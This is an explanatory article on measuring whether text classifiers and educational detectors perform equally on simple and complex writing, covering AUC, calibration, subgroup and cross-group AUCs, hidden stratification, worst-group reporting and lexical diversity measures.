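# Testing Whether Text Classifiers Work Equally Well on Simple and Complex Writing

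## What a text classifier does and how its performance is scored

A text classifier is a computer model that takes in a text and returns a score for whether it has some property. Email providers use text classifiers to catch spam, and online platforms use them to find abusive comments. Education researchers build classifiers, which they call detectors, to find signs of a behaviour or an idea in students' writing, such as a plan for solving a problem. Developers judge a classifier on a test set, a collection of texts that were not used to train it and that people have already labelled with the correct answers. A classifier can perform well on the test set as a whole but badly on some kinds of text in it, such as those with long, nested sentences or those with short, plain ones.

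### Detectors in education

Students in a single class can differ in age, first language and writing skill, and they answer the same question in very different words. For this reason, Zhang (2025) tested four detectors of student writing in *Examining the Robustness of Large Language Models across Language Complexity*, arguing that an unreliable detector may treat some groups of students unfairly.

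The texts range from one-line answers to exam essays. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) cites work in which classifiers of educational forum posts performed differently on posts by male and female students. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that large language models scored Estonian school-leaving essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters. Essay scoring puts a text on a scale instead of answering yes or no, but its performance can also differ between groups of texts. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes a study of psychology essays in which the machine marked weak work more leniently than the instructors did and strong work more harshly.

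Many educational detectors look for self-regulated learning, in which students direct their attention and effort towards a goal by planning, checking their progress and adjusting. Researchers have long measured it with questionnaires or by asking students to think aloud, but both methods take too much labour to use on thousands of students. Zhang, Baker and colleagues built detectors of self-regulated learning from students' typed answers and clicks on a mathematics platform in *Using Machine Learning to Detect SMART Model Cognitive Operations* (2022). They also compared the detectors' performance across demographic groups, which was unusual. They cite a review in which only 15% of educational data mining publications reported students' demographics.

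### From text to score

Building a detector usually starts with people reading a sample of texts and marking each one as having or lacking the property. Developers treat these marks, called labels, as the truth that the detector should reproduce. Because people disagree, two of them normally label some of the same texts first. Zhang, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Detect Socially Shared Regulation of Collaborative Learning*, did this with conversations among 36 high-school students, who worked in pairs to program a simulation of a moving truck. The researchers divided the conversations into 394 segments and had a language model summarise each one. Two researchers labelled samples of 20 summaries, discussed their disagreements and repeated this until Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, reached 0.7 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is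 perfect agreement). One researcher then labelled the rest.

Next, a language model turns each text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each embedding in Zhang's study had 1,536 numbers. Developers of earlier detectors often designed numerical features by hand, for example by counting a student's responses. Embeddings save that work, but their individual numbers have no plain meaning, so a developer cannot tell by inspecting them whether something like sentence length affects the result.

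The last component is a small model, often a neural network with one or two layers between input and output. Training adjusts the network until its output, typically a number between 0 and 1, comes close to the labels. For the truck conversations, the researchers put all segments from a session in the same set, either training or test. Testing the network on pairs of students it had been trained on could have inflated the results.

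A large language model can also classify a text directly, with no separate training. As *BTZSC* (2026) explains, the user gives the model the text and the candidate labels, then either takes the label the model gives the highest probability or extracts a label from its written answer. Ranking flagged texts requires a score, such as a probability, because a bare "yes" or "no" doesn't place one above another.

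Which method is better depends on the purpose. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) compared ten large language models with 26 embedding models. On eight classification tasks, the best embedding model averaged 90.8% accuracy and the best prompted model 85.2%. The embedding models had labelled examples and the prompted models had none, so the result applies where labelled examples already exist. Cost differed far more. Running the full 37-task benchmark cost $154 with the best prompted model and $0.11 with an embedding model of about the same overall quality.

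The scores from prompted models also depend on the prompt's wording. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), the best combination of model and prompt differed from human marks on a computer-vision exam by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. But a short instruction to grade strictly raised the average error to 8 points or more for 14 of 17 openly available models. A test result for a prompted classifier therefore applies to one model with one prompt. The methods for comparing simple and complex writing work for either kind of classifier because they require only the texts, labels and scores.

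### Thresholds and errors

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold. The classifier then flags every text whose score is at or above it. Suppose that seven students have explained how they solved a problem, and that a detector scores each explanation for whether it contains a plan:

| Text | Contains a plan (label) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.92 |
| B | yes | 0.81 |
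| C | no | 0.74 |
| D | yes | 0.60 |
| E | no | 0.60 |
| F | no | 0.35 |
| G | no | 0.10 |

Texts A, B and D are positives, meaning they truly have the property, and the other four are negatives, so the positive rate is 3/7.

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags A to E. These include all three positives, so its true positive rate, the share of positives it flags, is 1. They also include two of the four negatives, C and E, so its false positive rate, the share of negatives it flags, is 2/4. Its accuracy, the share of all texts it classifies correctly, is 5/7, or about 71%.

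Raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves only A, B and C flagged. The detector now misses D's plan but no longer wrongly flags E as having one, so the true positive rate falls to 2/3 and the false positive rate to 1/4. Accuracy is still 5/7, so it does not show that one kind of error has replaced the other.

Accuracy is even less informative when the property is rare. In the truck conversations, the rarest of the seven behaviours made up 7% of the segments. A detector that labelled every segment "absent" for that behaviour would have been about 93% accurate but missed every instance of it.

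### The ROC curve and the AUC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids depending on a single threshold by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, from the highest score to the lowest. For the seven texts, the curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing. It rises to a true positive rate of 2/3 as the detector flags A and B, then moves right to a false positive rate of 1/4 when it flags C. D and E have the same score, so the detector flags them together, and the curve moves diagonally to a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 1/2. The curve then moves right along the top to the corner as the detector flags F and G.

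The area under this curve is the AUC. A classifier that scores every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1. Scores unrelated to the labels give an AUC of about 0.5.

The area also has a meaning that requires no curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. To calculate it, pair every positive with every negative. Count 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 if the negative has the higher score, then take the average:

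$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} S(x_i, y_j)$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives, $x_i$ is the score of a positive, $y_j$ is the score of a negative, and $S$ is the value (1, ½ or 0) given to that pair.

The three positive and four negative texts make 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. A and B each score higher than all four negatives, which gives 4 points each. D scores lower than C, ties with E, and scores higher than F and G, which gives 0 + ½ + 1 + 1 = 2½. The total is 10½ points out of 12, or 0.875. Measuring the area under the curve gives the same number. Hanley and McNeil demonstrated the match on real data. One reader had rated brain scans of 109 patients on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans made 2,958 pairs, and both methods gave 0.893.

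With only 12 pairs, a single text can change the AUC a lot. If D had scored 0.75 instead of 0.60, the AUC would have been 1.

AUCs vary widely among detectors of student behaviour. The 2022 detectors on the mathematics platform scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Detectors for the truck conversations that used only the embedded words ranged from 0.50 for planning, which is no better than chance, to 0.82 for off-topic talk.

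A detector that always gives the more common answer can have high accuracy, but its AUC is 0.5 because every text gets the same score and every pair is a tie. Changing only the proportion of positives does not change the AUC. If each negative in the example appeared twice, the count would be 21 out of 24, which is still 0.875. *PredictaBoard* (2025) therefore recommends the AUC for comparing datasets with different proportions of positives. It is also useful for comparing groups of texts, because a behaviour may be more common in complex writing than in simple writing.

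### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a patient at extreme risk would then appear safe. Dividing the seven scores in the table by 100 would also leave their AUC at 0.875, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody.

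Such a change destroys calibration, the match between scores and real frequencies. In a well-calibrated detector, about 80% of the texts with scores near 0.8 have the property. Calibration matters whenever a teacher reads a score as a probability, and a high AUC is not evidence that a detector is well calibrated.

The AUC also does not show how the classifier performs at the threshold in use, or whether that threshold is sensible. The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For the tumour model, doctors often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each malignant tumour operated on. A school faces a milder form of the same choice. False alarms do little harm if a detector only triggers a hint, and more if it contributes to a grade. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that there is no AUC above which a model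 counts as useful, but they still consider it essential to report the AUC, along with a calibration check and a measure that accounts for the harm errors do.

### Groups and subgroup robustness

A group is a part of the test set whose texts share some feature, such as long sentences or an author of a certain age. Other authors write "subgroup" or "slice", and slicing analysis means evaluating a model separately on each one. The AUC within a group uses only pairs in which both texts belong to that group. The overall AUC also includes pairs that span two groups, so it is not simply an average of the group AUCs. The AUC gap is the AUC in one group minus the AUC in another. If a detector has an AUC of 0.85 on simpler texts and 0.75 on more complex ones, the gap is 0.10. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a study of dropout prediction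 at four US universities, uses the term for the largest difference between any two groups. With only two groups, the definitions agree apart from the sign.

A classifier has subgroup robustness if its performance is about the same across groups. "Robustness" has other meanings in machine learning, and a classifier can be robust in one sense but not in another. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause an error, as when a student adds "my plan is" to an answer that contains no plan. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that training a model to resist such alterations can make it worse on groups with few training examples.

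Performance on new kinds of data is also a separate question. A detector trained on mathematics explanations may fail on history essays because its training data included nothing like them. *Contextures* (2025) distinguishes this problem, domain generalization, from subpopulation shift, in which the kinds of data are familiar but their proportions change. Subpopulation shift could occur if a school starts admitting many more second-language learners.

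Subgroup robustness protects a classifier's accuracy when the proportions of the groups change. *ProME* (2026) points out that a model can perform well on the mixture in its training data and still fail on a rare group, and that failure matters more when the group becomes common. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of simple texts and 70% of complex ones. Its accuracy is 86% when four in five texts are simple, but falls to 74% when four in five are complex.

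## How a good overall figure can hide a weak group

A single figure for a whole test set combines the results of all its groups. Overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by group size. Overall AUC also includes comparisons between texts from different groups, so it can be higher than the AUC within every group.

### Accuracy

Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose that a detector correctly classifies 95% of the texts in a group that makes up nine tenths of the test set, and 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

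$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 91.5\%$$

The detector is wrong about two in five texts in the smaller group, yet its overall accuracy is only 3.5 points lower than its accuracy on the larger group. If the smaller group made up 1% of the texts, overall accuracy would be 94.65%, and the weakness would be almost invisible.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) found that large language models can classify hate speech well overall but do worse on statements about one group. They used HateCheck, a public test set in which 421 sentence templates each come in seven versions that differ only in the group mentioned, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. The four models they tested all had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and non-hateful statements classified correctly) of at least 0.95 on HateCheck as a whole. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful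 statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Only a seventh of the hateful sentences built from these templates are about women. Hy4's extra misses therefore raise its miss rate across all those hateful sentences by about 1.2 points and lower its balanced accuracy by about 0.6 points, which is easy to overlook.

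The seven versions share their wording, so the gap cannot be due to harder sentences about women. A comparison that doesn't control for wording can mislead. A third model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the shared templates alone, the difference shrank to 3.6 points. Most of the false alarms were statements containing slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, and HateCheck includes such statements only for some groups.

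Accuracy can hide a weakness even when it is calculated separately for each group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that a medical model had an accuracy of 0.89 but a true positive rate of only 0.10 for a group of male patients with a high body mass index. Few of these patients had the condition, so the missed cases hardly lowered the accuracy. The AUC avoids this problem within a group but has a different one when a test set combines several groups.

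### The overall AUC

Correctly ranked pairs that span two groups can make up for poor results within one of them. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) give a small example in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. One group has two positives, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and a negative with 0.4. The other has a positive with 0.6 and negatives with 0.7 and 0.3. The model correctly ranks eight of the nine positive-negative pairs, including all five that span the two groups, so the overall AUC is 8/9, or 0.889. But the one error, 0.6 against 0.7, is in the second group, which has only two pairs of its own, so that group's AUC is only 0.5.

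The AUC for positives from one group and negatives from another is called the cross-group AUC. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved that the overall AUC is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group AUCs:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{g}\sum_{h} p_g \, q_h \, \text{AUC}_{gh}$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of all positives that are in group $g$, $q_h$ is the share of all negatives that are in group $h$, and $\text{AUC}_{gh}$ is the AUC for positives from $g$ against negatives from $h$. When $g$ and $h$ are the same group, $\text{AUC}_{gh}$ is the ordinary AUC within that group.

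A larger example shows how much the cross-group pairs can matter. Suppose a detector's scores follow normal distributions, all with a standard deviation of 1. In each of two groups, the positives score 0.74 higher than the negatives on average, which gives an AUC of 0.70. But group 1's positives and negatives both score one point higher on average than group 2's, which could happen if group 1 contained the more complex writing and long sentences raised the detector's scores. Group 1 also contains 80% of all the positives and 20% of all the negatives.

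For normal scores with equal spread, each AUC depends only on a distance between averages:

$$\text{AUC}_{gh} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the average score of the positives in $g$ minus that of the negatives in $h$, in standard deviations, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. For positives from group 1 and negatives from group 2, $d$ is 0.74 + 1 = 1.74. For positives from group 2 and negatives from group 1, it is 0.74 − 1 = −0.26. The four kinds of pair contribute as follows:

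| Positives from | Negatives from | Share of all pairs | AUC | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.112 |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.570 |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.017 |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.112 |
| | | | **Overall** | **0.811** |

The overall AUC is 0.81, but the AUC within each group is only 0.70. Nearly two thirds of the pairs compare a positive from group 1 with a negative from group 2, and the detector gets most of these right partly because it scores everything in group 1 higher. The overall AUC therefore partly measures how well the detector separates the groups. A program that ignored the property and gave every text in group 1 a score of 1 and every text in group 2 a score of 0 would have an overall AUC of 0.80.

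The credit is sometimes deserved. If a behaviour really is more common in complex writing, complexity is evidence of the behaviour, and using it helps anyone who has to rank all the texts in a single list. But it doesn't help a teacher whose students all write simply, because every comparison in that class falls within group 2, where the AUC is 0.70.

With equal positive rates, the same shift in scores lowers the overall figure. If the two groups are also the same size, each kind of pair makes up a quarter of the total, so the overall AUC is the plain average of 0.70, 0.89, 0.43 and 0.70, which is 0.68. Compared with 0.70, the shift adds 0.19 for one kind of cross-group pair and subtracts 0.27 for the other. The loss is larger because the detector already ranked most pairs correctly, which left more room to get worse than to improve. If the high-scoring group had only 20% of the positives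 and 80% of the negatives, the overall AUC would be 0.53, barely better than chance. The AUC can therefore change a lot when the positives are spread differently across groups, even though it doesn't depend on the overall proportion of positives.

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, found an inflated combined AUC in real data and called it the AUC paradox. Their breast-cancer model had an AUC of 0.945 on American and British scans combined, but only 0.838 on the American scans and 0.892 on the British ones. Cancer was present in 31.4% of the British exams and 0.9% of the American ones, and the model tended to give British scans higher scores. About 77% of the pairs used to calculate the combined AUC matched a British scan with cancer against an American scan without it. Retraining the model with cancers drawn equally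 from both countries raised its AUC to 0.861 on the American scans and 0.918 on the British ones, but lowered the combined figure to 0.920. Choosing between the two models by their combined AUC would therefore have favored the one that did worse in both countries.

The overall AUC can be above chance even when the AUC within each group is near chance. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an artificial example in which the overall AUC is 0.67, but the AUCs in the two halves of the map are 0.48 and 0.51. The points are spread evenly within each half but are denser in one half than in the other, so the overall AUC reflects only the difference between the halves.

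Some other measures do not behave this way. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a classifier's probability and the true label (1 or 0). Because it is an average over single texts, as Sudjianto and Liu point out, it can never be better overall than in the best group, and the same is true of accuracy.

### Measuring each kind of pair

The remedy is to report the different kinds of pair separately. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, did this for classifiers that score online comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that could drive people out of a conversation. For each group, they treat the rest of the test set as the background and calculate three AUCs. In the worked example, group 2 is the background for group 1:

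| Measure | Positives from | Negatives from | What a low value indicates | Value for group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The classifier confuses positives and negatives within the group | 0.70 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | The group's negatives score too high, so false positives are likely | 0.43 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | The group's positives score too low, so false negatives are likely | 0.89 |

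For group 2, the last two values are swapped. The low value of 0.43 matters in practice wherever both groups share a threshold. If the average negative in group 2 scores 0 and the threshold is 1, the detector flags half of the negatives in group 1 but only 40% of the positives in group 2. A developer who compared only the subgroup AUCs would miss this problem because the two AUCs are equal.

Borkan and colleagues found a clear case of this in an early version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier. They tested it on 77,000 simple comments generated from templates with 50 identity terms. Among comments containing the word "homosexual", the classifier separated toxic from harmless ones well (subgroup AUC 0.98). It also almost always scored toxic comments with the word above harmless comments without it (BNSP AUC 1.00). But more often than not, it scored a harmless comment with the word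 above a toxic comment without it (BPSN AUC 0.43). The developers added harmless comments with such words to the training data for a later version, which had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

On real comments that mentioned an identity, the early version also generally had lower subgroup and BPSN AUCs for those under 100 characters than for comments of all lengths. The researchers traced this to the training data, where identity words were most strongly linked to toxicity in short comments.

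Kallus and Zhou's xAUC is the cross-group AUC for two named groups. When the test set has only two groups, it gives the same numbers as BPSN and BNSP. Kallus and Zhou also define the xAUC disparity, which is the difference between the xAUC values in the two directions (0.89 − 0.43 = 0.46 in the worked example). The disparity shows which group's members are at a disadvantage when everyone is ranked in one list.

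Kallus and Zhou applied the measure to data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They trained a model to rank people who did not reoffend above people who committed a violent offence. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so it seemed to work slightly better for Black defendants. In comparisons across the two groups, however, it favoured white defendants, ranking a white non-reoffender above a Black reoffender 81% of the time but a Black non-reoffender above a white reoffender only 60% of the time. The company behind COMPAS had cited similar AUCs within each group as evidence that the tool was fair.

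A cross-group problem can be easier to repair than a within-group one. Kallus and Zhou stretched and shifted one group's scores without changing their order, so that group's own AUC stayed the same. The two xAUCs became almost equal, at 0.724 and 0.716, and the overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. They offered this as an illustration and doubted that it was the right remedy in practice, since it applies a different scale to each group. Adjustments that preserve order cannot help a classifier that confuses positives and negatives within a group, because the scores are already in the wrong order.

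None of these AUCs detects a shift in scores that is too small to put pairs in the wrong order. In one simulation by Borkan and colleagues, a group's scores were clearly higher than the background's, but all three AUCs were at least 0.99. A badly placed threshold could still lead to unfair results for the group. To detect such shifts, the researchers added the average equality gap, which compares the group's positives with the background's positives, and its negatives with the background's negatives. The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither the group nor the background tends to score higher. In the simulation, it was 0.42.

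Merging the pairs into one figure brings back the original problem. Pinned AUC, an earlier measure, is a single AUC calculated on a group's texts mixed with an equal number from the whole test set. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) removed half of the harmless comments containing the word "gay" from their test set without changing the classifier. The pinned AUC for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the classifier had become less biased.

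### Groups that nobody has labelled

These measures work only when someone has already decided which groups to compare. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) drew attention to the groups that nobody thinks to label. They called the problem hidden stratification and found performance differences of up to 20% on medically important groups.

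Their best-known case is a model that looked for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays and had an overall AUC of 0.87. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, and a radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. After labelling the drains, the researchers found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with one and 0.77 for cases without. About 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been treated and hid the model's weaker performance on untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk.

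The researchers tried three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important groups in advance and label the test set accordingly, but they find only the groups they think to list. Experts can also look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but a rare group is easy to overlook. Or an algorithm can cluster similar cases and compare error rates between the clusters. On the chest X-rays, clustering produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of the cases had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On X-rays of bones and joints, it did not separate the known groups. A complexity test is an example of the first method, so it can reveal a weakness related to sentence length or vocabulary but may miss one related to something else, such as the topic.

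Clustering has since revealed larger gaps. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang et al., 2025) compared clustering with the usual division by recorded features such as age and sex. On chest X-rays, clustering found groups with an accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Dividing by recorded features revealed no group that weak. On images of skin lesions, clustering found a group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions that the model classified with only 5% accuracy. There is reason to be cautious about that figure, because the algorithm forms its clusters partly from the model's own predictions. It can therefore gather many of the model's false alarms into one group, which then has low accuracy because of how it was formed.

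### Reporting the worst group

One alternative to the average is to report the result for the worst-performing group. For the detector with 91.5% overall accuracy, the worst-group accuracy is 60%. This figure does not depend on the relative sizes of the groups, so good results on a large group cannot hide poor results on a small one.

Classifiers with nearly the same average accuracy can differ in how evenly they perform across groups. *UNMASK* (2026) compares several training methods on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, divided into 16 groups by the identity mentioned and whether the comment is toxic. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 77.67% over the 16 groups, and the methods designed to reduce bias were all within about half a point of that. But accuracy varied far less from group to group with those methods.

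Worst-group accuracy describes only one group, so it can hide how methods differ on the others. The method that the paper introduces had a worst-group accuracy of 66%, compared with 69% for a simpler method based on word statistics. But the new method was more accurate than the average of three rival methods on all eight non-toxic groups and less accurate on all eight toxic ones. The methods made different trade-offs between false alarms and misses, so their ranking by worst-group accuracy depended on which group was worst for each.

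Small groups cause a more serious problem, because chance alone can push their results far up or down. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four classifiers that try to distinguish AI-written from human-written text. One of them, Desklib, had a true positive rate of 0.65 on essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students and between 0.82 and 0.87 on essays by every other racial group. The lowest rate came from 184 essays, and each of the others from at least 2,000. Among school grades, the smallest group, with 52 essays, had the highest rate, 0.99. Desklib's rates for English learners (0.77) and other students (0.85) differ less, but each is based on about 4,000 essays, so chance is less likely to explain the difference.

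Picking out the lowest group accuracy increases the effect of chance, since it favors whichever group had the worst luck. Suppose a detector has a true accuracy of 80% in each of ten groups, and the test set has 20 texts from each. There is about a 60% chance that at least one group will show an accuracy of 65% or lower, even though no group is really weaker. The more groups a developer checks, the lower the worst result tends to be.

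A worst-group figure should come with the number of texts behind it and the results for the other groups. For an AUC, the numbers of positives and negatives both matter, because a group of 500 texts with only five positives still gives an unreliable result. Some researchers set a minimum group size. In their results for short comments, Borkan and colleagues showed only identities with more than 100 examples. A minimum removes the noisiest figures, but it also leaves out the smallest groups, and a classifier may be weak on those because its training data contained so few examples of them. Merging small groups gives steadier figures, but the merged figure can again hide a weak group.

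## Measuring the lexical, syntactic and semantic complexity of a text

To compare a classifier's AUC on simple and complex writing, a developer needs a complexity score for every test text. Linguists measure words, sentences and ideas separately, with several rival measures for each, and these can rank the same two texts in opposite orders. Two invented answers to the equation 2x + 5 = 13 will serve as examples:

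- **Answer A:** "I took away five from both sides because it was added on and that left eight and then I cut the eight in half and got four."
- **Answer B:** "Subtracting the added five from both sides of the equation leaves eight. Halving eight gives four."

### Variety and rarity of words

Lexical complexity covers variety and rarity. Variety, which linguists call lexical diversity, is high when a text seldom repeats a word. Rarity is high when its words are uncommon in the language. A text can have one without the other. "The cat sat while a dog ran home" repeats no words but uses only common ones, while a weak biology answer may repeat the rare word "mitochondria" in every line.

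A program measures word rarity by looking up each word's frequency in a large reference collection and averaging the results, usually after taking logarithms. A high average means that the words are common and the text is therefore simple. The average depends partly on topic, because a word like "denominator" is rare in newspapers but common in mathematics classes. A misspelling such as "becuase" hardly occurs in edited text, so it counts as a very rare word unless the program skips it.

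The simplest measure of variety is the type-token ratio (TTR). Tokens are all the words in a text, and types are the different words:

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{V}{N}$$

where $V$ is the number of types and $N$ the number of tokens. Answer A has 27 tokens and 23 types, so its TTR is 0.85. Programs differ in what they count as a type. Some treat "is" and "were" as two types, while others reduce both to "be". A misspelling usually adds a type, so poor spelling can raise the variety score.

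The TTR falls as a text gets longer, because writers keep reusing words such as "the" and "and" while adding fewer new ones. The first 12 words of answer A are all different, which gives a TTR of 1. The next 15 include four repetitions, so the TTR for all 27 words is 0.85, although the style has not changed. A developer who sorted answers by TTR would therefore put many in the "varied" group just because they are short.

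### Four corrections for length

Heinz-Dieter Maas proposed an index in the early 1970s that replaces the two counts with their logarithms:

$$\text{Maas} = \frac{\log N - \log V}{(\log N)^2}$$

With natural logarithms, a text of 100 words with 70 types scores (4.605 − 4.248) / 4.605² = 0.017. With 50 types, it scores 0.033. A higher value therefore means less variety. This is easy to get backwards, and Zhang's 2025 study of four detectors did so.

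Maas values from different programs may not be comparable. In the supporting information for *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, Bestgen (2024) ran three programs on the first 165 words of *Alice in Wonderland*. One gave 0.0442 and the other two gave 0.1386. Bestgen attributes the difference to the first program reporting the square of what the others report. The programs must also use different logarithms, since 0.0442 is the formula above with base-10 logarithms and 0.1386 is the square root of the formula with natural logarithms. Texts rank the same under either version, but a cut-off copied from a study that used the other version could be meaningless.

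The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is the average number of words a text can run before its TTR falls to a set level, usually 0.72. The program reads from the first word and recalculates the TTR after each one. When the ratio drops below 0.72, it closes the segment, provided that the segment has at least ten words, and starts a new one. The words left over at the end count as a fraction of a segment:

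$$\text{fraction} = \frac{1 - \text{TTR of the leftover words}}{1 - 0.72}$$

To calculate MTLD, the program divides the number of words by the number of segments, counting an incomplete last segment as a fraction. It then repeats the process from the last word to the first and averages the two results. A higher MTLD means a more varied vocabulary.

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) is the average TTR across overlapping windows of fixed length, usually 50 words. The first window covers words 1 to 50, the second covers words 2 to 51, and so on to the end of the text. A higher score means more variety. Because every window has the same length, MATTR does not penalize long texts. But the first and last words of a text fall in fewer windows than those in the middle, so they count for less. Bestgen demonstrated this in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token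 Ratio (MATTR)* with an artificial text of 200 words, of which 48 occurred once and the rest were all the same word. Moving the block of 48 from one end to the middle raised the score from 0.176 to 0.338. Real texts are less extreme, but in 180 texts by learners of Italian, the words that occurred only once were also unevenly spread, with more at the ends of some texts and more in the middle of others.

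HD-D, short for hypergeometric distribution diversity, asks what the TTR would be, on average, if the text were cut to a random sample of $n$ words, usually 42. No actual sampling is necessary. For each type, the program calculates the probability that such a sample contains it at least once, adds up these probabilities and divides by $n$:

$$\text{HD-D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{N-f_i}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\right]$$

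Here $f_i$ is the number of times type $i$ occurs in the text, and the fraction is the probability that the sample does not include it. In a text of 100 words, a sample of 42 has a 42% chance of including a word that occurs once, a 67% chance for one that occurs twice, and a 99.7% chance for one that occurs ten times.

Answers A and B are too short for samples of 42 words, but samples of 16, the length of answer B, are possible. Answer B's TTR is still 14/16, or 0.875. In answer A, each of the 20 words that occur once has a 0.593 probability of appearing in a sample. The probability is 0.843 each for "I" and "eight", which occur twice, and 0.944 for "and", which occurs three times. These probabilities sum to 14.48, and dividing by 16 gives 0.905. Answer A is therefore more varied than answer B at equal length, although its plain TTR is lower (0.85 against 0.875).

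### How well the corrections work

Researchers disagree about which index of lexical diversity is least affected by text length, largely because they test the indices differently. McCarthy and Jarvis (2010), in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*, found that only MTLD, of the indices they compared, did not vary with text length. They still advised using MTLD, HD-D and Maas together, since each seemed to capture something about vocabulary that the others missed. Zenker and Kyle (2021) cut 4,542 essays by learners of English into pieces of 50 to 200 words and found that MATTR was the most stable of nine indices.

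Kyle, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*, did the same with speech. They took the first 400 words of 793 interviews with Japanese learners of English, divided them into pieces of various lengths, averaged the scores for each length and correlated the averages with length. A correlation near 0 means that length hardly matters:

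| Index | Size of correlation with length, pieces of 50–400 words | Pieces of 50–115 words |
|---|---|---|
| MATTR (50-word window) | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Maas | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| MTLD | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| HD-D | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| TTR | 0.87 | 0.75 |

On these figures, MATTR and MTLD are safe, Maas is safe only for longer texts, and HD-D is unsafe. Bestgen reached almost the opposite conclusion about HD-D. He objects to cutting a text into pieces because it changes which words appear together. If the conclusion of an essay repeats its introduction, the repetition affects HD-D for the whole essay but not for the separate pieces. Bestgen instead made shorter versions of each text by keeping one word in every two, three or four from beginning to end. He then measured agreement between the versions on a scale where 1 means that length has no effect. HD-D scored above 0.999 on two sets of learner essays.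 MATTR and MTLD came next, and Maas and the TTR were among the worst.

Bestgen's mathematical argument is convincing, because the expected variety of a random 42-word sample does not depend on the text's length. But in real texts, the mixture of words changes as the text gets longer. Someone who speaks for longer tends to move to new topics, and a random sample then draws on all of them, which may be why HD-D rose with length in the interviews. That increase is genuine variety, but a developer who sorts answers by HD-D could still end up with the longer ones in the "complex" group. Treffers-Daller concluded that it is safest to limit the range of text lengths or keep length constant.

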